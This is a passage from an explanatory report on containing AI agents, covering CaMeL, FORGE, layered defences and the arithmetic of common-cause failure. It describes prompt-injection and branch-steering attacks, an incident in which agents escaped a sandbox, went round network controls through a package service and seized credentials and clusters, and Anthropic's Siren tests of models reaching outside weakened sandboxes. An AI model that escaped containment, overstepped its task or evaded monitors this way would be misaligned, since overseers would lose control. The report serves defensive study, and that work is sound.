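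An outsider could also replace John's address with their own. The program would then run exactly as written and send them the schedule. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, but a policy could block sending a private schedule to an address taken from a document that outsiders can edit. However, John's real address would come from the same document and carry the same labels. The policy would therefore also block the legitimate task unless the user confirmed the address, which brings back the approval requests that people accept without reading.

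Finally, an outsider could send an invitation that puts a false meeting in the calendar. The agent takes the schedule from a permitted source and e-mails it to the right person without violating any policy, and John goes to a meeting that doesn't exist.

If the interpreter, labels and policies are correct, untrusted text can't add an action to the plan or cause an action that a policy forbids. The e-mail may still be false, and John may be unwise to rely on it. The stranger who typed a recommendation into the server's login form can't open port 22 through a CaMeL agent, but the recommendation may reach the administrator in the agent's report. A policy could keep all text derived from the logs out of the report, but the report would then contain little information.

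The design also depends on the planning model being trustworthy. That is a reasonable assumption when the danger is prompt injection from outside, but containment has to work even when the danger is the AI itself. A planning model with an aim of its own could write a program that e-mails the schedule to anyone, and only the policies would stop it. The design doesn't help when a user pastes in a harmful prompt either, as in Anthropic's exercise with the cloud credentials, because the planning model treats the user's request as trusted.

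### Steering the plan and crossing between agents

Many plans include decisions that depend on what the agent finds, and these give attackers an opening. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planning model never sees the screen, it has to write instructions for every situation it can foresee. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for ordinary office tasks with well-defined tools.

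One of these branches might close cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. They call this attack "branch steering" because the attacker picks among steps that the plan already contains. Checking the screenshot against the web page's underlying code stopped some versions of the attack but not others. A policy for clicks would also be hard to write. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that designs like CaMeL assume tools with a clear meaning. "Send e-mail" has one, but a click at a point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file.

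The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly treated the text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and e-mailed the data to the outside address.

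Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data, much as parameterised queries separate the two in databases. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models and 949 attack attempts per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

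The average combines very different results for different models. Without any CaMeL protection, 36% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models no longer need the protection, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model tested so far. The warning seems right, because the main advantage of a structural guarantee is that it covers attacks nobody has thought to include in a benchmark.

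Software can also check a fixed plan before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the program into a finite set of states and test every path through it against formal rules. One of their rules for a security team requires an agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Schneider showed that a monitor watching a single run can't enforce a rule that something eventually happens, but a checker can verify such a rule for a plan whose steps are all known. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path so the planning model can repair the program. The method rejects some safe plans because it allows for loops running any number of times. It confirms only that the plan includes a step for closing the ticket, not that anyone has dealt with the incident.

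### Rules that treat the agent as untrusted

Access control can work without a trustworthy planning model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that doesn't rely on assumptions about how an agent reasons. It records which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action, and checks the action against formal rules before it happens. One rule blocks an e-mail to an outsider if the e-mail depends on both untrusted text and a sensitive file. Each dependency may be harmless on its own, and a check on the e-mail alone would miss the combination.

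FORGE was tested on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks with prompt injections, using the older model GPT-4o. Every configuration in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, to keep the model on task.

| Protection | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Limiting the agent to tools chosen in advance | 73.4% | 3.1% |
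| FORGE, with rules about where each action's details came from | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, with stricter rules from a design called Fides | 33.2% | 0.6% |

Some of the attacks counted as successes were attempts that FORGE had blocked. Without them, the rates for the two FORGE configurations were 0.2% and 0.3%. The remaining attacks all worked through the agent's final written answer to the user, which FORGE didn't check, though it had closed nearly every other route.

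*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a test even closer to the containment problem, in which researchers inserted harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model completely. Limits on what the agent could do stopped most of them, including every attempt to send money, but 18 attacks still succeeded across the 609 test cases. In four of the 18, nobody had written a rule against that combination of actions. The limits lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points in separate tests.

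All these systems enforce the rules they are given, so much depends on who writes the rules and how. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because its job is fixed, but an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a programmer who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is finished. The agent should be allowed only to open that page and write in its comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, but by then the agent has read text that anyone could have posted.

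Correct rules can also lose their meaning before they reach the program that enforces them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential properly but would deliver anything to anyone. The allowlist entry for Anthropic's servers failed similarly when it let Claude Cowork upload files to an attacker's account. Zhou and Zhang propose requiring that the finished system allow only effects that the approved policy allows. Software can check this if someone has accurately described what each tool does. Such a formal description may cover sending a summary to Alice, but it won't cover what the summary leads her to believe.

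### Light, medium and heavy containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* sorts containment methods by what they cost the people who use them. The designs above fit these levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About the same as adopting a software library | Fixed business rules for a customer-service agent |
| Medium | Noticeably worse performance or harder development | CaMeL for agents with well-defined tools |
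| Heavy | Severe loss of performance or usefulness | Multiple-choice output; CaMeL for general desktop work |

Light containment can improve an agent's work. When Palumbo and colleagues turned an airline's written rules into FORGE policies, three models' average success rate at handling customers rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, because the monitor stopped mistakes such as cancelling non-cancellable bookings. Average running time increased by about 5%.

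How much CaMeL reduces performance depends heavily on the task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In later tests on a set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They had not switched on any data policies, which would probably have blocked some further tasks.

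On the desktop, Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected version completed 62 by this measure, but only 31 on the first attempt. It used nearly twice as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Better planning models should reduce these losses, since the quality of the plan mattered far more than which model read the screen.

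In 2016, *The AGI Containment Problem* said that light containment was enough for the research of the day, but probably not for systems that could improve themselves. A year later, Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers would disable something essential to get round an awkward restriction. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports from field testing that developers did turn protections off entirely when policies were too narrow for agents to do their work.

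The stricter designs still seem mostly confined to research. Google and Microsoft researchers have released code for CaMeL and Fides. Palumbo and colleagues ran trials of FORGE in OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but users of those products don't have it by default. In Copilot Chat, it stopped the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. According to Zhou and Zhang, the industry's emerging standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another cover identity checks and broad permissions. Under such broad permissions, an agent allowed to send the administrator a report can put anything in it.

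## What can defence in depth achieve against a system that searches for gaps?

Every control described so far lets something through. Security engineers usually respond with defence in depth, which means using several overlapping safeguards so that no single failure defeats the whole defence. The company in the server example could keep its port rule, run the agent in a virtual machine, have a language model check each report for requests to change the firewall, and require a second engineer to approve any change. How much this helps depends on whether one attempt can defeat several safeguards at once and on what happens after an attempt fails.

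### Slices and nested boxes

The best-known model of layered defence is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains that each safeguard in the model is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. Reason was thinking of accidents in fields such as medicine and nuclear power, where the holes line up by chance. An AI agent that keeps trying different approaches may find where they line up.

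*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes organisations that mistake one model for a layered defence because they have given it safety training and careful instructions. The paper calls this a donut, a single layer with a large hole. More training shrinks the hole but doesn't add a layer. The paper also advises against using a model to guard itself, since a prompt injection that works on the agent could also work on its guard.

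*The AGI Containment Problem* proposed a stricter arrangement of nested layers, in which a system can attack an outer layer only after breaking the ones inside it. The system would first have to gain control of its own process, perhaps by "thinking about" a number that overflows somewhere in its code, and then break out of the virtual machine before it could attack the host. Intrusion detectors would flag each break so that developers could shut the system down before it got further. The detectors would ideally be in the outer layers, where the system would have more trouble finding or disabling them.

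But in the sample design, two routes lead through the system's outputs to a much higher level of control without breaking out of the virtual machine. Babcock and colleagues considered these routes more critical to defend because they "decrease the effective depth of the containment system". The server report takes such a route. It passes through the opening that each layer provides for output, so neither the virtual machine nor the port rule hinders it. Of the company's four safeguards, only the monitor and the second engineer examine the report's content.

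### What a layer is worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth. The basic calculation extends the one for two-person approval. If three layers miss an attempt with probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃, and they fail independently, all three miss it with probability

m₁ × m₂ × m₃.

If layers fail independently, three that each miss 10% of attempts together miss 0.1%. Dung and Mai calculate that ten such layers would miss one attempt in ten billion. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which all ten layers fail in exactly the same conditions, so together they still miss 10% and nine of them add no protection.

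Most real systems are probably somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of attempts defeat every layer, perhaps because they exploit something that all the layers rely on, and each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall. Each layer then misses about 5.3% of the remaining attempts, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. If the layers fail independently on those remaining attempts, the totals are:

| Number of layers | Missed if all failures are independent | Missed if 5% of attempts defeat every layer |
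|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

With three layers, the shared weakness raises the overall miss rate about fiftyfold, and adding more layers hardly reduces that rate. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each layer misses 10% of attacks in both columns. To see it, an engineer would have to run the same attacks against all the layers and count how many get past every one.

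These percentages apply to attempts picked at random. A system that guesses this way would need about 690 attempts for an even chance of getting through three independent layers, but only 14 if the layers share the weakness. A system that can work out which attempts belong to the 5% will succeed nearly every time, so the 5% figure is then almost useless for estimating the risk.

### Why safeguards fail together

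Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure: several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness. They studied it in software long before anyone used language models as monitors. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority result. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 students each write a program from the same specification, then running every version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers working separately had tended to make mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

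Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller gave a general account of such failures in 1989. Applied to two safeguards, it goes as follows. Some attempts are harder to catch than others, so each safeguard's chance of missing varies from attempt to attempt. Averaged over all attempts, the chance that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + covariance,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two average miss rates, and the covariance measures whether the safeguards struggle with the same attempts. If they do, it is positive, and the pair performs worse than the simple product suggests. If one safeguard is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the pair does *better* than independent safeguards would. Two layers that each miss 10% of attempts, but never the same ones, together miss nothing.

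This means a less reliable safeguard can add more protection than a more reliable one. Suppose a company has a monitor that misses 10% of attempts and wants to add a second safeguard. A similar monitor that misses only 5%, all of them attempts that the first also misses, would cut the share missed by both to 5%. A cruder check that misses 20%, but independently of the first monitor, would cut it to 2%. For the same reason, Dung and Mai would often favour funding research on techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable techniques that fail together. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. Their analysis is theoretical and covers training and design methods, so it gives no failure rates and does not cover monitors or sandboxes.

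Language models make common-cause failure more likely, because companies often use the same model, or close relatives of it, for several jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one family of models writes, protects and tests. A model will tend to overlook the same flaws when reviewing code as when writing it. The problem is worse than it was for the students, who only had similar educations. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it. Using a different company's model as the monitor may therefore help less than it seems to.

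Safeguards that don't use a language model can also share a weakness. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The operating system inside the machine enforces four of them, so an agent that gained full control of that operating system could switch off all four. The other two would survive because they are enforced from outside, and Anthropic relies mainly on them.

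A shared assumption can have the same effect. Anthropic's defences inside the model judge an agent's actions by what the user wants, so when an employee was tricked into submitting a harmful prompt, further defences of the same kind would have been no more likely to catch it.

### Attempts, alarms and second chances

The calculations so far leave out what happens after a failed attempt. A burglar who sets off an alarm usually doesn't get to try the next window, but an agent can often try again unless something stops it.

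Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and someone or something detects it and stops the agent with probability d. Otherwise, nothing happens and the agent tries again. If P is the probability that it eventually succeeds, then

P = s + (1 − s − d) × P,

because after an attempt that neither succeeds nor ends the run, the agent is back where it started. Solving for P gives

P = s / (s + d).

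If s is 0.001, as with three independent layers, the outcome depends heavily on d:

| Chance per attempt of detecting and stopping the agent | Chance that the agent eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

A detector that stops only one attempt in 20 cuts the agent's chance of eventual success from certainty to about 2%, because the agent has to avoid it hundreds of times. But an alarm counts towards d only if it leads a person or program to stop the agent. If staff ignore every alarm, d is zero and the agent succeeds if it keeps trying. OpenAI staff investigated an alarm on 27 June but let the tests continue, so the alarm did nothing to stop the agents.

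Automatic responses avoid this problem. Anthropic has since deployed a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect when a model under test is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms interrupt some tests, which is tolerable in a laboratory but less so for a customer halfway through a job.

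The formula also assumes that stopping the agent ends the search. If 35 copies of the agent act independently and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%. If the copies share what they learn, a stopped agent's discoveries can help the rest. To benefit from a high d, operators therefore have to be ready to stop every copy and remove what the stopped agent left behind.

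It also matters whether a system can attack the layers one at a time. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and the system has to beat all three at once and start again after every failure, it needs 1,000 attempts on average. With nested layers, it may be able to break one, keep its position and work on the next. It then needs about 10 attempts per layer, or 30 in total.

This is why Babcock and colleagues combined their nested layers with detection. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past a layer and a 5% chance of ending the run, the agent gets past any one layer with probability 0.10/0.15, or two-thirds, and past all three about 30% of the time. If the chance of being stopped rises to 20% per attempt, it gets past each layer a third of the time and past all three less than 4% of the time. *The AGI Containment Problem* also lists among its requirements a reset that returns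 the machine to a clean state, which helps by undoing the agent's progress.

### One attempt and a hundred

Companies rarely publish figures that allow such calculations, but Anthropic has given two for prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt them, about 5–6% succeeded.

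If each of the 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance, the total would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰,

or about 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, which is odd at first sight, since attackers who learn from their failures ought to do better than attackers who don't.

Rounding could explain it. A true rate of 0.055% would be reported as roughly 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 5.4% of the time. Correlation could also explain it, because some scenarios in the benchmark may be much easier to attack than others. Suppose 92% of scenarios are impossible to break, and each attempt on the other 8% succeeds one time in 80. The average success rate for single attempts is then exactly 0.1%, but 100 attempts succeed at least once in only 5.7% of scenarios, because most of the repeated attempts go into scenarios that can't be broken.

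These explanations lead to very different forecasts for a more persistent attacker. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate would be about 42% if rounding fully explains the figures, but would level off at 8% if the fixed set of weak scenarios does. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is closer, or how much the attackers gained from adapting. To know how a defence will hold up under a long search, a developer has to measure the attack success rate at several numbers of attempts.

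The figures also concern outsiders trying to misdirect Claude. To stop the agent itself from going beyond what the user asked for, Anthropic relies partly on auto mode, which automatically checks an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic says it catches roughly 83% of this overeager behaviour, so about 17% gets through. If an agent overreached ten times, and each check were independent, the chance of at least one action getting through would be 84%.

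That is still a large improvement on people who approve nearly everything, and many overeager actions do little harm. But the 17% and the 0.1% can't be multiplied to show that only about one injection in 6,000 would get past both defences, because nobody has shown that the checker performs as well on injected actions as on overeager ones. Text that misleads the agent might also mislead the checker. Anthropic says that protection in the model will never be completely effective and can't be the only defence.

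### Siren

In November 2026, Anthropic published a test that separates an agent's ability to leave a sandbox from its tendency to do so. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the task. Agents in the Trail of Bits and SandboxEscapeBench experiments had been told to escape, but in Siren the model is neither told to leave nor given permission.

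*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes 26 sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and tasks from software development and operations. The bait may be a login credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet. Most scenarios also contain a "tempter", such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Combining these elements produces more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. Six models were tested without the safeguards that Anthropic's products add. Each weak sandbox ran inside a hardened virtual machine with no internet access, so an agent that escaped its sandbox was still contained.

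The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios. They seldom used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Their rates of misaligned use were 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models did better. Training them to respect boundaries may have contributed. Some of the improvement might disappear outside a test, since Mythos 5.2 so often suspects that it is being tested. The rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the models, so they are weak evidence of how often agents leave sandboxes in ordinary use.

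O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried three mitigations. They added a description of the sandbox to the model's instructions, with six rules about its limits, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something the model had not been given. They also gave the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, as an alternative to exploiting them or giving up. Finally, they used auto mode to check each action. The only available figure for auto mode alone is from a replay of recorded sessions, reported in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026).

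| Mitigation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Description of the sandbox and its rules | Models reached outside 68–96% less often |
| Reporting tool | The rate of reaching outside fell by 7–33 percentage points |
| Auto mode | Blocked 96–100% of the cases of misaligned use in the replay |
| All three together | Models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios; misaligned use fell to zero in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5 |

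According to Faisal, removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by at most 6 points. Removing wording that gave the model wide powers over the machine, or that asked for a thorough search and an account of it, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Much of the reaching outside therefore looks like an overly generous reading of the task, and an operator who writes "do whatever it takes" in an agent's instructions makes that reading more likely.

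Every barrier in the test had a flaw that someone had put there, so the test can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any barrier. 杨 reports Anthropic's more cautious position that the mitigations don't replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

The rules and the reporting tool reduce the number of escape attempts by a model that is willing to cooperate. This is very useful if most escapes come from misunderstanding or excessive zeal, as they seem to in Siren. But containment is supposed to limit a system whatever it tries to do. If a model understood the rules but had its own reasons for leaving, the sandbox would still have a hole in it. Only auto mode could then stop the model, and the 96–100% figure comes from replaying the actions of models that had no reason to disguise them.

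### Decoys outside the wall

Anthropic also used Siren to test a safeguard that works after an agent has escaped. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes a new way to use honeytokens, which are decoys, such as fake passwords, that defenders leave where nobody has a legitimate reason to look. Defenders traditionally wait for someone to use the decoy. But an agent has to send what it reads back to its model to decide what to do next. A program can therefore search each request for the decoy and block the request before it reaches the model, so the agent can't continue.

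*Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed 1,753 Siren sessions, of which 1,294 contained an escape. Honeytokens would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those, or 93%. The 74% escape rate in these sessions is far above the newest models' rates, so the replay is evidence of how well honeytokens catch escapes, not of how common escapes are.

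The check only compares strings, so a persuasive message can't stop it from blocking a request. It also doesn't need a list of the ways out of a sandbox. These advantages over a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning make the two unlikely to fail on the same attempts. Under Littlewood and Miller's formula, that lowers the chance that an attempt gets past both.

However, nothing had blocked the agents in these sessions, so they had no reason to adapt. Anthropic warns that an agent whose helpers keep failing might start encoding their output, and an encoded decoy no longer matches. By default, Anthropic's tool prevents one workaround by putting the decoy into the helper's error message, so that the main agent's next request is also blocked if it repeats the error. An attacker who learned a company's decoy could also put it into the company's prompts and stop its agents from working until somebody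 changed the decoy.

### Independence in practice

OpenAI concluded from its own incident that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for prevention, detection and mitigation. The events of July show why independence matters. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, as a second layer should. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, the package service.

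Artifactory was a common cause of several failures. It gave agents a route round the network controls and a place to share what they had learned. Responders had removed the attackers' access earlier in July, but on 19 July new agents found code and other material left over from earlier attacks in a part of the service that anyone could read. With this short cut, they decrypted a signing key, issued themselves a new administrator credential and used it to gain control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

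OpenAI writes that independent controls force a group of agents to get round all of them at once. That is true only if the agents can't keep their gains between attempts. These agents could keep them, so their situation was closer to the 30-attempt case in the calculation above than to the 1,000-attempt case.

OpenAI also recommends using AI agents to attack one's own systems continually, because a change that seems unrelated to security can open a gap. This is sensible, but testing agents that run on the same model as the agents being contained may overlook the same things. The concern in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies here, and some tests by people or unrelated tools would be worth the extra cost.

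One layer of defence can also interfere with another. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to large companies, their security teams asked why their endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack, could not monitor the agent's activity. Claude was contained in a virtual machine, which the software could detect only as a single process and could not inspect. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

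The formula for repeated attempts shows how such a trade can go wrong. If s = 0.001 and d = 0.05, the agent's overall chance of success is 2%. Suppose a new layer of isolation halves s but also blinds a monitor, so that d falls to 0.005. The agent's overall chance rises to about 9%, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed. If the isolation instead cuts s to a hundredth, the overall chance falls to 0.2%, and losing the monitor was worth it. A good virtual machine may well reduce s that much. Companies have to make this comparison for each system, which is difficult because they seldom know either s or d.

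### Time, damage and advice

Layers make an escape take longer, which helps if someone uses the extra time, though there may not be much of it. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less than a day, and a company whose staff review alerts every morning could have missed most of it.

Layers that limit damage are easier to rely on, because they help even if every estimate of s and d is wrong. An agent can't leak credentials that never enter its sandbox or delete a database it can only read. Anthropic gives limiting damage more weight as models improve. It writes that better training has steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing as people give agents more access. A year before writing this, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 that access was routine.

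None of these layers sets a limit that holds against a stronger system. A miss rate describes how a defence performed against the attackers who tested it. If 5% of attempts defeat every layer, and today's models find them only by luck, the defence may look adequate for years. A model that recognises such attempts would get through almost every time, even if the layers hadn't changed. SandboxEscapeBench went from partly unsolved to fully solved within a couple of months. Repeated testing with the strongest available model can shorten how long a company relies on an outdated miss rate, but it can't establish the miss rate for the next model.

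Advice that people trust is harder still to defend against. Isolation doesn't stop a persuasive server report from misleading its readers. Adding monitors that read the report helps somewhat, but if none of them can check whether the closed port is really why the backups fail, they share the same gap, and three monitors may be little better than one. Running a test backup adds more depth than another monitor because the test misses errors for different reasons than the monitors do.

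Detection is also weakest here. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned document steers an agent into sending out files, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The firewall's log would likewise show only an authorised administrator changing a rule. No alarm goes off, so d is close to zero unless the company gives the change an expiry date or has someone check later whether the port still needs to be open.
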